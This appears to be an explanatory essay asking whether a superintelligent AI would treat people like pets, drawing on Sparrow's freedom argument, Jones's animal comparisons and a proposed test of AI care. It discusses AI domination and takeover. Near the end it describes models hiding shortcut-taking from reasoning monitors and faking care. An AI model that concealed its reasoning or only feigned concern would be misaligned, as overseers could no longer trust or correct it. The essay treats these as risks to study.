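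Owners who are attached to an animal don't always want it to have offspring. American farmers kept their old horses after buying tractors but bred few replacements, and most pet owners have their animals neutered. An AI that was fond of the people it knew might let them all live out their lives in comfort, but prefer that something other than their children replace them. Its affection would prevent a massacre but not extinction. For people to continue, the AI would have to want there to be people in the future, as bison breeders want there to be bison.

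### Living under a kind owner

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky reportedly said in 1970 that people might survive only if computers allowed it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the AI were kind.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does interfere. A dog with the run of the house is unfree because the owner could shut the door at any time. A government can have power over its citizens without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. People could neither challenge nor overthrow a superintelligent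 AI. Sparrow expects that they would flatter it, as pets try to please their owners, and worry about losing its favour.

A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy him. He doubts that people could impose such a limit, and thinks that making an AI's motives permanent would make any mistakes in them permanent too. He concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence and values freedom has strong reason to halt the research.

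Sparrow's argument is about how well people would live, and it gives no reason to think they would be less likely to survive. It does count against Hinton's and Barnett's proposals. Parents dominate a baby too, but the baby outgrows this and people under an AI might not. Barnett's comparison with the individual in society works because other citizens, roughly equal in power, enforce the law. That protection would be gone if the AI could ignore all of them together.

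People can also gradually become dependent on AI without a takeover. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) starts with his two dogs, which have good food, free healthcare and a secure home. He then compares five kinds of animal life with ways people might live with AI.

| Animal | Its life with people | A similar life with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | The owner provides everything | AI orders the food, watches people's health and arranges their company |
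| Cat | It comes and goes, and can ignore its owner | AI helps, but people can refuse it |
| Reptile | It chooses within an enclosure that someone else designed | People choose within limits that AI sets |
| Bird | It is safe, but its cage is too small for its abilities | People stay creative inside systems too rigid for them |
| Fish | It depends entirely on its tank | AI runs the whole environment, and people are healthy until it fails |

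Matt Jones worries less about superintelligence than about products already on sale, such as sensors that monitor older people at home. He thinks people may accept such care gradually, as wolves came closer to the campfire. His team at Swansea University worked with older people on a system that shows residents their own data as heat maps and stories, so they can interpret it themselves. He calls the wider aim "human re-wilding", which means giving people back choices even when they choose inefficiently.

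Of the five lives, the cat's is the most attractive to anyone who shares Sparrow's concern, because the cat can leave. But it can leave only while its owner keeps the cat flap unlocked. People would be sure of having a cat's freedom only while they could still manage without the AI.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can explain what they want, hold others to promises and vote on new technology. These abilities make treaties and contracts possible, but speech alone is a weak protection. Slave owners understood what the people they enslaved were saying, and newborn babies are safe in most societies although they can't negotiate. An AI would also be able to talk, and would probably be better at persuading people than they would be at persuading it.

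People have a greater advantage, which is that they make the AI themselves. No domestic animal had this advantage. Horses had no influence over what farmers cared about, and people's fondness for dogs evolved without anyone planning it. Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can test it before giving it power. The advantage is worth little if they do this badly.

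Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a test of how an AI treats weaker ones. In their example, a household robot lives with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a faulty toy and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot is rewarded only for running the house well, so any help it gives that doesn't improve the household's results suggests care. The idea is useful, but the pass mark is odd. An AI passes if it scores high on controlling and using the weaker agents and shows only limited care for them, because the test is modelled on how people treat animals. People treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools, so an AI that passed might treat us either way. The test is only a proposal and has no results yet.

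Serpell traces pet-keeping to the instinct to help raise children, and an AI has no children, so it might feel nothing like human affection. It might instead value people for a reason no pet owner has, such as curiosity about its makers. It also might not share human failings like getting bored with a pet that has grown up. The record of how people treat animals they don't need is therefore a poor guide to what an AI would do.

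### Whether training can instil care

Current methods can make an AI behave considerately most of the time, but developers can't yet show that it does so out of care. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Similarly, an AI rewarded for sounding as if it cares about people might learn to sound that way without caring about them.

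Testing a model before release also can't show how an AI would treat people it didn't need, because the AIs that developers can test today still depend on people for electricity and chips.
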